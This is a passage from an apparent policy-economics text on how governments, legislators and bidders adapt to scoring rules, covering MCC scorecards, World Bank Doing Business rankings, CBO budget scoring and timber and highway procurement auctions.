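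These changes probably weaken the incentive to reform. By Öhler and colleagues' reasoning, governments make less effort when they doubt they will be rewarded. The agency has now canceled grants that several countries had qualified for. A government may also decide that minerals or a useful port would help its case more than better schools. Liberia became eligible for a second compact in December 2024, and the agency is now assessing whether a program there would benefit the United States by supporting the supply of critical minerals.

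Some governments are still trying to meet the MCC's scorecard. Liberia's finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which held a four-day retreat in October 2026 on the "pathway from scorecard to MCC compact eligibility", according to AllAfrica's *Liberia* (2026).

### Ranking the rules on paper

One of the Millennium Challenge Corporation's (MCC's) original indicators was the number of days it took to start a business, which came from *Doing Business*. In remarks the MCC published, Simeon Djankov, who created *Doing Business*, said that because of the MCC, 24 countries had approached his team about reforms or about being measured. Between 2002 and 2006, the median time in low-income candidate countries fell from 62 days to 43. The MCC presented this as a sign of its influence, but the median alone doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the MCC rather than to the *Doing Business*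 ranking or a general trend toward cutting red tape.

The day counts in *Doing Business*, which the World Bank first published in 2003, came from questionnaires about an imaginary firm. The Bank asked lawyers, accountants and other professionals in each country what the rules required of this firm, typically a locally owned limited company with between 10 and 50 employees in the country's largest business city. The questions covered matters such as registering the company, getting a construction permit, paying taxes and enforcing a contract. Using the same imaginary firm everywhere made countries easy to compare and was far cheaper than surveying thousands of real firms, but it also meant that a government could raise its score by changing a regulation in one city.

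From 2005 the Bank combined the answers into an overall ranking. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found that governments responded to being publicly ranked and chose reforms strategically to improve their position. In an experiment, they also found that a country's rank affected how professional investors saw its prospects, so a government had reason to care about its rank even if it doubted the method. Dozens of countries set up reform committees that used the Bank's indicators.

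Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government set a target of reaching the top 50 in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking and made individual ministries responsible for individual indicators. The Bank measured India in Delhi and Mumbai, so the government gave those cities special attention. After they moved building applications online, India rose from 181st to 52nd for construction permits in one year. Its overall rank rose from 142nd in the October 2014 report to 63rd in the October 2019 report.

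Some of these reforms were real legislation, such as the national bankruptcy code that India passed in 2016 to replace a tangle of older procedures. *Doing Business* later raised its estimate of what creditors would recover when a firm failed, from 26.5 cents on the dollar to 71.6. The new figure was based on how lawyers expected one imaginary case to go under the code. By 2024, creditors had recovered about a third of what they were owed in cases resolved under the code, according to India's insolvency regulator. Many of those cases involved firms that had been failing for years, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a reader of the ranking would have expected creditors to recover much more.

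A country's rank can also change because the scoring method does, even if its government does nothing to improve or to game its score. Sandefur and Wadhwa (2018) argue in *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise in Doing Business Rankings* that revisions to the method accounted for much of India's early progress.

### Pressure on the scorekeepers

Governments could improve their rank by changing their laws or by pressuring the people who calculated it. Changing laws is adaptation to a criterion, whether it turns out to be improvement or gaming. Pressuring the people who calculate the rank corrupts the selector, which could happen even with a perfectly designed scorecard.

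In 2020 the World Bank suspended *Doing Business* after finding irregularities in its data for four countries. China ranked 78th in the report published in 2017 but should have ranked 85th. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that senior managers had pressed staff to find ways to raise China's score while the Bank was seeking its members' support for more capital. It also described pressure over Saudi Arabia's data in a later edition. The Bank ended *Doing Business* the same month. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the China changes, was head of the International Monetary Fund by 2021. She disputed the findings about her role, and the Fund's board kept her in the job.

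The scandal is therefore weak evidence of whether reforms in India or anywhere else were real. A country could have improved its laws honestly and still been overtaken by one whose figures the staff had altered. Better protection for the staff would have prevented the alterations, but it would not have stopped governments from improving the law in two cities without changing practice.

### Asking the firms

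*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the legal times in *Doing Business* with the waits firms reported in the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys, a separate project that asks managers how long their firms waited for such things as an operating licence, a construction permit or the release of imported goods. The legal times were a poor guide to the reported waits. Many firms waited much less than the rules implied, and firms in the same country often reported very different waits.

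Their explanation is that where regulation is strict and enforcement weak, firms make deals more than they follow rules. A builder with a friend in the permit office gets a permit in a week, while a rival waits for months. Cutting the legal time from 200 days to 50 would raise the country's score but change little for the first builder. It might help the rival if officials followed the new limit. The surveys are also incomplete, because they leave out people who looked at the procedure and never started a firm.

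Studies of company registration fill part of that gap by counting new firms. In *License to Sell*, Bruhn (2011) studied a Mexican reform that made registration much quicker. The reform reached municipalities at different times, so she could compare those that had it with those still waiting. The number of registered businesses in the eligible industries rose by about 5%. Most of the new owners had been employees, and few existing informal businesses registered because of the reform. The extra competition reduced established business owners' incomes by about 3% but probably benefited their customers.

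In *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?* (2014), Branstetter and colleagues found something similar in Portugal. A new one-stop shop led to more firms and more jobs. The extra firms were mostly small, in low-technology businesses, and less likely than others to survive.

Both reforms had effects beyond the change in law, and both studies could show this because the number of firms and jobs was never part of the *Doing Business* score. The studies don't show that reforms made for the ranking are as effective. Mexico began its program in 2002, before the ranking existed. A government that wants only the points could get the same score by shortening the legal procedure without training the clerks or fixing the computer system.

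The World Bank has tried to close this gap with *Business Ready* (B-READY), the successor to *Doing Business*. It scores regulations, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how efficiently the system works in practice. To measure that efficiency, it uses surveys of firms as well as expert questionnaires. It publishes separate scores and no overall ranking. In its first edition, which covered 50 economies in 2024, the average score was about 66 out of 100 for regulations and about 50 for public services. A government that passed good laws and did nothing more would produce the same pattern, but the two scales measure different things, so the difference doesn't prove that anybody was gaming.

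The MCC now uses B-READY too, in its indicators for starting a business, market competition, access to international markets, land rights and employment, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards*. A government that wants an MCC grant therefore has more reason than before to care what happens to firms after it changes the law. But the surveys that Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett used as an independent check now count toward the scores governments are trying to raise. A ministry could speed up permits for the kinds of firm most likely to be surveyed, and researchers would then need another check, such as the dates on a random sample of permits.

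AllAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reported in November that Liberia had passed by meeting 12 of the 22 MCC indicators, including control of corruption. A day later, AllAfrica's *Liberia's Anti-Corruption Performance Declines* (2026) described the new Ibrahim Index of African Governance, a separate assessment by a private foundation. On that index, Liberia's anti-corruption score fell by 12.2 points between 2016 and 2025, the second-largest fall in Africa, partly because its score for public procurement procedures dropped steeply. Both results can be right, because the MCC checks whether Liberia is above the median for countries with similar incomes, while the Ibrahim Index shows whether it has improved or declined over time. The decline is more relevant to whether the scorecard has made Liberia's government more honest.

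A second index is a check on the first only if its information comes from a different source. The MCC's government accountability indicator combines a political index from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, with a bribery risk score from TRACE, an anti-bribery organisation. Kenny notes that the TRACE score draws partly on Bertelsmann's index, and so does the World Bank index that the MCC uses for personal freedom. If Bertelsmann's experts form a better opinion of a government, all three scores can rise together and look like three separate pieces of evidence that the country has reformed.

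## Bills written to a budget office's score

The US Congress writes bills to suit a budget estimate, known as a score, that its own staff calculate under rules it made itself. When a committee approves a bill, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency with about 270 employees, estimates how much the bill would change the federal deficit. The nonpartisan staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) do the same for taxes.

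The proposers here are the members of Congress and the staff who write bills. If they change a bill and its score improves, the bill may cost less, or its cost may have moved outside what the score counts.

### How a bill gets its score

Analysts start with the *baseline*, a projection of the budget and the economy which assumes that current laws on spending and taxes will generally stay in place (CBO, 2026). They estimate how the bill would change spending and revenue in each year compared with the baseline, then add up the changes over the *budget window*, which is now ten years. They allow for people's reactions, such as companies reorganising to avoid a higher tax, but often leave out effects on the whole economy, especially for spending bills.

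The result is a single figure, even though CBO (2025) lists many reasons for uncertainty, including vague wording, limited data and behaviour that is hard to predict. Westmoreland's *Standard Errors* (2006), a study of how budget rules distort lawmaking, points out that nobody expects the figure to prove correct. Congress has agreed in advance to treat it as correct because its rules require a number.

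Part of scoring a bill is forecasting, which takes judgement. The rest follows conventions that anyone can look up, such as the baseline and the ten-year window.

A bill's score can affect whether it passes, although CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* describes the estimates as only advisory and enforcement as the job of the House and Senate budget committees. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. Tax and spending bills can pass with a simple majority through a process called reconciliation. Each committee's part of the bill must stay within a limit set by Congress, and the bill must not raise deficits in any year after the window. A party with a narrow majority may therefore be able to pass a bill with one score but not with another.

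Bressman and Gluck, in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, surveyed 137 congressional staff who draft laws. One said drafters start with a number and "retrofit the policy to the score", sending the Congressional Budget Office draft after draft. Another avoided catch-all terms, even in lists he didn't mean to be complete, because they raised the score.

### Tax cuts with an expiry date

Suppose a tax cut would cost $100 billion a year, and a bill may add at most $800 billion to deficits over ten years. A permanent cut would break both of the Senate's conditions, because it would cost $1 trillion over those ten years and more after them. A cut that expires after eight years would meet both, because it would cost $800 billion in total.

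The lower score is accurate if the tax cut ends. But letting it end would raise people's taxes, so a later Congress will probably want to extend it.

President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts phased in slowly, and nearly all of them were due to end in December 2010, nine months before the budget window closed. The estate tax shrank until 2009, disappeared for 2010 and was due to return in 2011. Westmoreland observes that starting and stopping tax rates several times under one law has no economic or business logic and makes sense only because of the budget rules. In 2010 Congress extended the cuts for two years, and in January 2013 it made most of them permanent, though not for the highest earners. The expiry date saved some money, but far less than in the original score.

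The JCT estimated that President Donald Trump's 2017 tax law would cost about $1.5 trillion over ten years. The law cut the corporate tax rate permanently, but most of its cuts for individuals were set to expire at the end of 2025. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, estimated that the law could end up costing $2.2 trillion, and *Broken Budgeting* (Sarin, 2026) contrasts the two figures. Sarin, a law professor who worked in the Treasury under President Joe Biden, also notes that the JCT's figure left out the law's effects on the wider economy.

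Democrats have used short expiry dates too. Their Build Back Better bill, which passed the House in 2021 but not the Senate, would have extended a larger child tax credit for only one year.

### Premiums first, benefits later

The health reform law that Democrats passed in 2010 included the Community Living Assistance Services and Supports (CLASS) program, a voluntary insurance scheme for long-term care. Members would pay premiums from the start, but the program would pay no benefits for its first five years.

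As a simplified example of the effect on a score, suppose an insurance program collects $6 billion in premiums every year. It pays out nothing for the first five years, then $1 billion in year 6, $2 billion in year 7, and so on up to $15 billion in year 20.

| Period | Premiums | Benefits | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | $60 billion | $15 billion | $45 billion saved |
| Years 11–20 | $60 billion | $105 billion | $45 billion lost |

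Over 20 years the program breaks even, but its score is a saving of $45 billion.

The real figures followed the same pattern. CBO expected the version in the House's health bill to collect about $123 billion in premiums over ten years and pay only $20 billion in benefits. It scored the version that became law as saving about $70 billion, roughly half of the deficit reduction it expected from the whole health law. Suderman complained in *CLASS dismissed* that supporters had cited the total deficit reduction as a reason to pass the law.

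The delay could be justified as ordinary insurance practice. Any long-term care insurer collects premiums for years before it pays most claims, and a waiting period discourages people from joining only when they already need care. The law also required premiums to cover all the benefits. But counting the early surplus as a saving for the government was misleading, because the program would need the money later.

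In the law's defense, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *CLASS* points out that the health law still reduced the deficit by $73 billion over ten years without the program's premiums. It adds that Congress left CLASS out when it checked the law against its pay-as-you-go rule, which requires new benefits and tax cuts to be offset by savings elsewhere. The $70 billion made the law look better, but the law didn't need it to satisfy the rule.

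CBO had warned in July 2009 that effects after the ten-year window "could be quite different", and that the government would have to reduce benefits and raise premiums to keep the program solvent. But under the ten-year convention, CBO still had to report a saving.

In October 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would not implement CLASS because it had found no way to make the program pay for itself. In *The CLASS Long-Term Care Insurance Program* (2011), CBO explained that its next baseline would assume no program, so repeal would no longer count as giving up billions in premiums. Congress repealed CLASS in January 2013, in the same law that made most of the 2001 tax cuts permanent. The program never collected a premium, so it produced neither the $70 billion saving nor the losses that might have followed.

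### Choosing the baseline

By 2025, most of the 2017 tax cuts for individuals were about to expire, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent. Under CBO's usual baseline, which assumes that expiring tax cuts expire, an extension would have counted as very expensive. The Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee therefore adopted a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that the cuts would continue, so extending them counted as costing almost nothing.

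CBO published estimates under both baselines. The first row of the table comes from CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter about the part of the Senate bill that contained the tax cuts. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) gives the figures for the whole Senate bill, and the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* gives those for the final law.

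| What CBO scored | Ten-year deficits, against current law | Ten-year deficits, against current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tax part of the Senate bill, June 2025 | Up nearly $3.5 trillion | Down $0.3 trillion |
| Whole Senate bill, June 2025 | Up nearly $3.3 trillion | Down $508 billion |
| Law as enacted | Up $3.4 trillion | Down $366 billion |

In each row the two estimates differ by about $3.8 trillion, although the bill and the forecasts of people's behaviour are the same. The choice of baseline also affected what the Senate could pass by a simple majority. In a letter answering the committee's senior Democrat, CBO said the tax part would add more than $1.5 trillion to deficits and also raise them after 2034 if measured against current law, but would do neither if measured against current policy.

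There is a reasonable case for the current-policy baseline. A family whose tax rate stays the same hasn't received a new tax cut, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, accused critics of misleading the public by assuming that the cuts would end. CBO's usual baseline is inconsistent, because it assumes that some large spending programs, such as food stamps, will continue after their legal authority runs out. Five years before the dispute, Brady (2020) asked CBO to show current-policy figures as extra context in *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports*. Democrats had also used this comparison. In 2013 the Obama administration said that making most of the Bush tax cuts permanent would reduce the deficit, though CBO estimated that it would add about $4 trillion compared with current law.

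The argument's weakness is that Congress had already used the expiry date to lower the 2017 law's score. Suppose the $100 billion-a-year tax cut from the earlier example expires after eight years and Congress then extends it for ten more. Under a current-law baseline, the first score is $800 billion and the second is $1 trillion, which together cover the full cost of $1.8 trillion. If the first score uses current law and the second uses current policy, the total is only $800 billion. Either baseline could give a fair account if Congress used it every time.

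The 2025 law also set new expiry dates, including on tax breaks for tips and overtime pay, which lowered its scored cost. American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* reports that making ten temporary provisions permanent would add another $858 billion to deficits. A future Congress could adopt a current-policy baseline and extend them at almost no scored cost.

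The new baseline did help families plan. The Senate no longer needed expiry dates on the 2017 tax cuts, so they no longer had to expect their tax rates to change on a fixed date.

In this case, Congress changed the scoring rules to suit a bill, rather than writing the bill to suit the rules as it did in the other two. The case also differs from the *Doing Business* scandal, in which World Bank managers pressed staff to alter a country's results, because the Senate changed its rules openly and CBO's staff reported what the bill would cost under the old ones. The episode is therefore better evidence about who controlled the criterion than about whether CBO could resist pressure.

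### Why the gaming gathers at the conventions

None of these three manoeuvres depended on deceiving CBO about how people would behave. An analyst can reject an implausible claim about behaviour, such as that nobody will avoid a new tax, but has to score the law as written even if they think Congress will extend a tax cut. CBO pointed out that the saving from CLASS wouldn't last, but this didn't change the ten-year total.

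Changes at these boundaries are also easy for the proposer to make. If a payment moves from the last day of the window to the day after, the whole amount drops out of the score, but the recipient waits only one more day. A change that really saves the same amount usually requires somebody to pay more tax or receive less.

The risk is therefore greatest where a scoring convention departs from the actual cost and a small change to the bill can exploit the difference. Robert Reischauer, then CBO's director, described this to a House committee in 1993. The pay-as-you-go rules then covered a fixed period ending in 1995, and he said it became easier to push a proposal's costs past that year as it approached.

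Congress has tried lengthening the budget window. According to Sarin, it covered one year in the 1970s, often five in the 1990s, and later ten. Westmoreland notes that the Senate added a ten-year test to its five-year one partly to stop drafters from delaying costs. The longer test exposes costs in years six to ten, but the 2017 tax law and CLASS both benefited from the ten-year limit. A 20-year window would have shown that the insurance program in the example only broke even, but forecasts are less reliable over longer periods.

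An easier check is to look at the last year of the window as well as the total. In the example, the program saves $45 billion over ten years, but in year 10 it takes in only $1 billion more than it pays out, and that surplus is shrinking by $1 billion a year. This check wouldn't help with a tax cut that expires in year 8, because its cost in year 10 is zero. Congress would need a second estimate that assumes the cut continues.

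### When a lower score means a lower cost

Much of the adaptation to scores probably does save money. The National Taxpayers Union (2024), which campaigns for lower taxes, explains that lawmakers often ask CBO for informal estimates while drafting a bill, so they can deal with unexpected costs before the formal score. CBO provides informal estimates and other technical help thousands of times a year.

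The 2010 health law is the best-known case. Bressman and Gluck cite news reports that drafters continually adjusted the bill to change its score. CBO expected the final version to reduce the number of uninsured people by about 32 million. The $73 billion of deficit reduction that didn't depend on CLASS came from provisions such as higher taxes and lower payments to health providers. The score gave Congress an incentive to find this money, though the same bill also included the misleading CLASS saving.

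The 2003 law that added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older people, is another example. President Bush and a Republican Congress had set aside $400 billion over ten years, which wasn't enough for generous coverage all year round. So the law covered drugs up to a certain amount, then stopped until a patient's spending was very high. This gap saved the government money, so it was an improvement in budget terms. But as Westmoreland says, it had no medical justification, and patients who reached it had to pay for their own drugs.

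Medicare's hospice benefit has a similar history. It covers only people whose doctors expect them to live six months or less. A former senior Medicare official told Westmoreland that the limit was set for fear that many people would choose hospice care. The limit reduced spending by keeping some patients out.

It is hard to tell how often redesigning a bill saves money without making the policy worse. CBO and JCT keep most of their early estimates confidential, so the public rarely sees the more expensive drafts that committees abandoned. An expiry date added to improve a bill's score, by contrast, stays visible in the published law. Published laws therefore probably make gaming look more common, relative to real savings, than it is.

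### Good policies that score badly

The same conventions that hide costs can also hide benefits. Westmoreland deliberately looks at cases where nobody was trying to manipulate the score. In the 1990s, Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, generally covered childless adults under 65 only if they were disabled. As a result, people with HIV often couldn't get drugs that would prevent disability until they were already disabled.

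Members of Congress repeatedly introduced bills to change this. The drugs would have cost money from the first day, but CBO's analysts expected savings on hospital care to start only in year six, just after the five-year window closed. Other researchers estimated that the savings would exceed the total cost by year eleven, so even a ten-year window might have been slightly too short.

The score also leaves out savings that go to anyone other than the federal government. Westmoreland imagines a federal program to vaccinate people against pandemic flu. Every dose counts as a cost, but an avoided hospital stay counts as a saving only if a federal program such as Medicare would have paid for it. A drafter could improve the score by vaccinating only people covered by such programs, even if checking who qualified cost nearly as much as vaccinating everyone.

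Levy (2018), in *CBO Scoring of Secondary Effects*, gives the example of tax collection. Under the scorekeeping guidelines, extra money for the tax authority counts as spending, but the extra taxes its staff collect don't count as an offset. Congress cut the authority's budget by 15% between 2010 and 2016. The guidelines made the cuts look like a pure saving, though they weren't the only reason for them.

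In other cases the score may be accurate but still a poor guide. In 1979 a congressional review estimated that covering a pneumonia vaccine would cost Medicare a net $4.40 for each person vaccinated, partly because those people would live longer and need other treatment. That would be a poor reason to refuse the vaccine even with a better forecast. The problem is the choice of target, as with the safer school crossings in the road-safety example.

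### What budget experts would change

Sarin argues that the conventions favor small government and tax cuts over long-term investment. A program for young children, for instance, costs money now but produces benefits when the children start work, well after the window closes. This criticism of the window is fair, but drafters can also use the window to make a new benefit look affordable, as with CLASS. Sarin blames the rules rather than the people who apply them, and wants Congress to ask for estimates of long-term benefits as well as costs.

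Allen Schick, a political scientist who studied federal budgeting, was harsher. In 2005 testimony that Sarin quotes, he told a House committee that phasing provisions in and out to get a good score was "highly damaging" to the process, though he had no solution. Thomson Reuters' *Tax Package's Deficit Impact Is Only Part of the Fiscal Equation* reports a different objection from Wendy Edelberg, a former CBO official. During the 2025 debate, she worried that people were talking too much about the deficit when the bill would also reshape taxes, energy policy and the social safety net.

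Stricter rules help only if Congress follows them. The pay-as-you-go law of 2010 prohibited moving costs outside the window, but Congress can waive it, and did for the 2017 tax cuts.

Others want CBO and the JCT to publish the computer models behind their scores. One objection is that drafters would then game the models too, but *How to Reform the CBO and JCT*, from the newsletter libertylensecon, argues that congressional staff already do this slowly, by making small changes to a bill's wording and asking for a new estimate each time. It also argues that outside researchers could find and fix errors in published models. Drafters might still discover new weaknesses in the forecasts. But the expiry dates, the CLASS saving and the 2025 baseline relied on conventions that were already public, so keeping the models secret would not have prevented them.

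## Public tenders: binding promises, skewed bids and AI evaluation

Governments award many public contracts by tender, a competition in which they announce the scoring rule and companies then submit bids. The winning bid becomes part of the contract, so a company can owe a lot if it doesn't deliver what it offered, whereas members of Congress owe nothing if a law costs more than estimated. Tenders have led to both gaming and improvement. American timber companies learned to write bids that scored higher than the amount the companies would actually pay, while road builders in California, under a different rule, finished much sooner.

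### Bidding on a miscounted forest

The US Forest Service sells companies the right to cut timber on public land. Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, studied the format it used in the western states:

1. The Forest Service surveys a tract and publishes an estimate of how much timber of each species it holds.
2. Companies usually survey the tract themselves. Each then offers a price per unit for each species.
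3. The Forest Service multiplies each company's prices by its own estimated quantities. The company with the highest total wins.
4. The winner has several years to cut the timber, and pays for what it actually removes at the prices it offered.

Charging for the actual timber makes sense because surveyors can easily misjudge a tract. For instance, they can't always see insect damage from outside a tree. A company that had to pay a fixed sum would bear the whole risk of a bad estimate, and would bid less to make up for it.

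But the Forest Service uses one set of quantities to choose the winner and another to calculate the bill. Suppose it estimates that a tract is half Douglas fir and half western hemlock, while a company's own surveyors estimate that 60% is fir. The table extends an example from Athey and Levin.

| Prices offered (fir, hemlock) | Score per unit | Payment per unit if 60% is fir | Payment per unit if 40% is fir |
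|---|---|---|---|
| $100, $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $50, $150 | $100 | $90 | $110 |
| $60, $160 | $110 | $100 | $120 |

The first two bids tie, but the second saves the company $10 a unit if its surveyors are right. In that bid, the company puts a high price on the species that the Forest Service overestimated and a low price on the other, which is called skewing. The saving equals the gap between the two prices multiplied by the error in the estimated share, here $100 × 0.1. In the third row, the company uses the saving to outbid an honest rival. Its score is 10% higher than in the first row, but the government receives the same $100.

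This is gaming, although the company has not lied and will pay every price it offered. It is also a gamble, because if only 40% of the timber turns out to be fir, the skewed bids cost the company more than the even one.

To find out whether companies did this, Athey and Levin matched the bids in 697 auctions held in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990 with records of the timber that the winners later cut. In 45% of the auctions, the Forest Service's estimate of the species shares was wrong by more than 5 percentage points. The next table shows how many winners skewed their prices by more than $20 per thousand board feet, the standard unit of timber.

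| Error in the estimated share | Auctions | Winner skewed the profitable way | Winner skewed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 points | 480 | 233 | 138 |
| Less than 2.5 points | 217 | 87 | 82 |

When the Forest Service's estimates contained more error to exploit, winners usually skewed their bids in the profitable direction, and larger errors went with larger skews. They skewed in either direction about equally often when there was little error. The pattern remained after Athey and Levin allowed for the public information about each tract, so the companies must have been using what their own surveyors found, as well as any tendency they had noticed in the Forest Service to overcount certain species.

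Skewing also helped companies win. In the auctions where minimum prices didn't restrict the leading bidders, the winner's skew averaged $78, compared with about $38 for the fourth-placed bidder.

### What skewing cost the government

On average, the Forest Service collected 9% less than the winning bid. About three quarters of this shortfall came from companies cutting less timber than the Forest Service had estimated. Skewing accounted for the rest, about $3.50 per thousand board feet, compared with an average winning bid of $125.

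Even the $3.50 may not have been a loss. If several companies know that the tract is 60% fir, each can afford to bid more, as in the third row of the first table, and competition will push bids up until most of the saving is gone. Athey and Levin's estimates fit this account. An extra 5 points of error widened the gap between bid and payment by about $4, but it also raised the winning bid by $3.22, so the government was only about 76 cents worse off. The margin of error is wide, though, and the data are also consistent with a loss of $3.70, nearly the whole gap.

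Skewing can also change who wins. In 17% of the auctions, one of the losing bids would have brought in more money for the timber that the winner cut. The difference came to about 1.7% of total revenue. Athey and Levin doubt that the government could have collected this money, because companies would have bid differently under any other rule.

The same format is common in road building. Massachusetts and 40 other states rank bids on estimated quantities but pay for actual ones, according to a policy brief on Bolotnyy and Vasserman's *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*. Here the government is the buyer, so a firm gains by charging more for items whose quantities the government has underestimated.

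Suppose a state expects a job to take 100 units of concrete and 100 of asphalt, but it will take 120 and 80. An efficient firm with costs of $95 a unit bids $100 for each material and scores $20,000. A less efficient firm, with costs of $100 a unit, has spotted the error. It bids $150 for concrete and $48 for asphalt, for a lower score of $19,800. It wins, and the state pays $21,840 for work that the efficient firm would have done for $20,000. Gao, Zhang and Zhao, in *Uncertainty in Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, cite evidence from Luo and Takahashi that skewing bids can raise costs by selecting inefficient contractors.

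### Should a buyer forbid skewed bids?

The Forest Service tried to limit skewing with a rule from 1993. A company's price for a species, divided by the minimum price for that species, could be at most twice its average bid divided by the average minimum price. If the minimum is the same for every species, no price can be more than twice the average bid, so the bid of $50 and $150 would still be legal.

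The rule is more useful when a species is rare. Suppose the minimum price is $40 a unit and the Forest Service estimates that 10% of a tract is cedar. Without the rule, a company could offer $640 for cedar and $40 for everything else, and its average bid would be $100. If it then found almost no cedar, it would pay little more than $40 a unit. The rule would cap its price for cedar at $200.

Companies also skew their bids less than they could, because they dislike the risk. A company that cared only about its average profit would put the whole amount it bid above the minimum prices on one species, but many of the winning bidders Athey and Levin studied spread it over both. Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023) found that companies bidding for bridge maintenance in Massachusetts offered lower prices on items whose quantities were harder to predict, which reduced their exposure to surprises.

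If firms choose uneven prices partly to protect themselves from risk, a ban could lead to higher bids, because firms that can't reduce their risk may charge more for bearing it. *Bidding a la Hicks*, a theoretical paper on auctions with risk-averse sellers, challenges prohibiting skewed bids. Better estimates are a safer remedy. The gain from a given skew is proportional to the error in the estimates, so a survey that halves the error also halves the gain, and firms can still hedge.

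### Paying road builders to hurry

Slow roadworks delay drivers, but a contractor chosen only on price has no reason to avoid those delays. California's transport department therefore awarded some highway contracts on both price (A) and the number of working days promised (B), a design known as A+B. It multiplied the days promised by the value it put on each day of delay to drivers, added the price, and chose the bid with the lowest total.

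Suppose each day of roadworks costs drivers $20,000.

| Contractor | Price | Days promised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 200 | $14 million |
| B | $11 million | 130 | $13.6 million |

Contractor B wins. The department pays $1 million more than it would have paid A, but drivers avoid 70 days of roadworks, a benefit worth $1.4 million to them.

Without a penalty, A could promise 100 days, score $12 million, win, and still take 200. The contract prevents this by charging for each late day. If the charge is $20,000, A will owe $2 million for finishing 100 days late. To recover that money, it has to raise its price to $12 million, which brings its score back to $14 million, the same as if it had promised 200 days.

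A smaller charge wouldn't be enough. At $10,000 a day, A needs to add only $1 million to its price. Its score is then $13 million, so it beats B, and drivers get the slow job. To remove the gain from lying, contractors must expect to pay at least as much for each late day as a day is worth in the score. If the department collected only half of what it was owed, it would need to charge $40,000 a day.

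Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, compared A+B contracts with otherwise similar ones that California awarded between 2003 and 2008. Contractors finished the A+B jobs 30–40% faster, and the gain to commuters exceeded the increase in what the state paid. Lewis and Bajari modeled how firms decide whether to bid and what to offer, and estimated that switching every contract to an efficient version of A+B would bring a net gain of $1.14 billion, nearly 22% of the contracts' total value.

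The faster completion is an improvement that commuters could see. Part of it may have come from choosing firms that were already quick, and part from firms working faster than usual, but the state benefits either way. The evidence isn't from a randomised trial, so other differences between the two groups of contracts could account for some of the gap in speed. A firm in a hurry might also lay a worse road surface. A score based on price and days doesn't penalise this, so the state has to rely on inspections to catch it.

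### A promise with a price

Gao and colleagues found that even with late charges, more than two thirds of California's A+B contracts finished earlier or later than promised. Bad weather or a late delivery can make it very expensive to keep to a schedule, and a contractor will then weigh the cost of catching up against the charge. In effect, the contractor has agreed to a price for each day of delay rather than to a fixed completion date.

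If that price is wrong, contractors will make poor choices. California pays a bonus for each day saved, but it is smaller than the charge for a day lost. Suppose each day of work costs drivers $20,000, and the contract charges $12,000 for a late day and pays $5,000 for an early one. A contractor who has fallen behind and could recover a day for $15,000 will pay the charge instead. One who could finish a day early for $10,000 won't do so. In both cases drivers would have gained more than the faster work cost.

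Gao and colleagues compare A+B with lane rental, where the contractor pays a fixed fee for every day it occupies the road. If the fee equals the daily cost to drivers, the contractor has the right incentive whatever goes wrong, and the contract no longer depends on a promised date. They estimate that lane rental would cut the combined cost to drivers and the state by an average of $41 million, or 43%. Drivers' costs would fall by $62 million, but construction would cost more. These estimates come from a model that assumes contractors don't mind risk. Those who do would probably charge more to accept an open-ended daily fee.

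### When a claim becomes a commitment

A scored promise becomes a commitment when the selector can check it afterwards and enforce it. The department doesn't need to know in advance whether A can finish in 100 days, because A knows its own abilities better and, with the right charge, has no reason to exaggerate them.

Enforcement alone isn't enough, however. The Forest Service made winning bidders pay the prices they had offered for timber, but it scored those prices on estimated quantities and charged them on actual ones. In the highway contracts, by contrast, the department counted days both when it chose the winner and when it calculated the charges, so a contractor couldn't improve its score without taking on a matching cost.

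The method also needs an outcome that arrives soon and that nobody can seriously dispute, such as the day a road reopens. In the road-safety example, the interior ministry promised that its speed checks would prevent 120 deaths a year when its analysts expected 40. A fine for each promised life not saved would be much harder to apply.

One problem is chance. In a country with about 900 road deaths a year, luck alone typically moves the annual total about 30 away from its average. A ministry that promised to avoid 60 deaths and avoided 40 could blame bad luck, and nobody could prove it wrong after one year. Averaging over ten years would reduce the typical effect of luck to about 9 or 10 deaths. But by then cars, traffic and other laws would also have changed, and the ministry could argue that deaths would have risen without its policy. To settle the argument, the government would need to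 estimate how many people would have died without the policy, and the ministry could dispute that estimate too.

Fines for broken promises may also deter ministries less than construction firms. A firm that finishes late loses its owners' money, although a firm close to bankruptcy may promise anything. A fine on a ministry only moves public money from one account to another, and the minister who made the promise may have left office. If fines did hurt ministries, honest ones might avoid policies with uncertain results, even very good policies.

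The government could enforce something easier to verify, such as the number of speed checks carried out by December. That would expose a ministry that never meant to do the work, but not one that did all the checks on quiet roads where they saved nobody, because the number of checks is only an indicator. For slow outcomes, then, enforceable contracts can guarantee that a policy is carried out, but not much about whether it works.

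### Five hundred proposals instead of ten

Many public contracts are for things that are harder to score than timber or days. An agency that buys software or support services usually asks for written proposals, and evaluators judge how convincing they are. Generative AI has made convincing proposals much easier to write.

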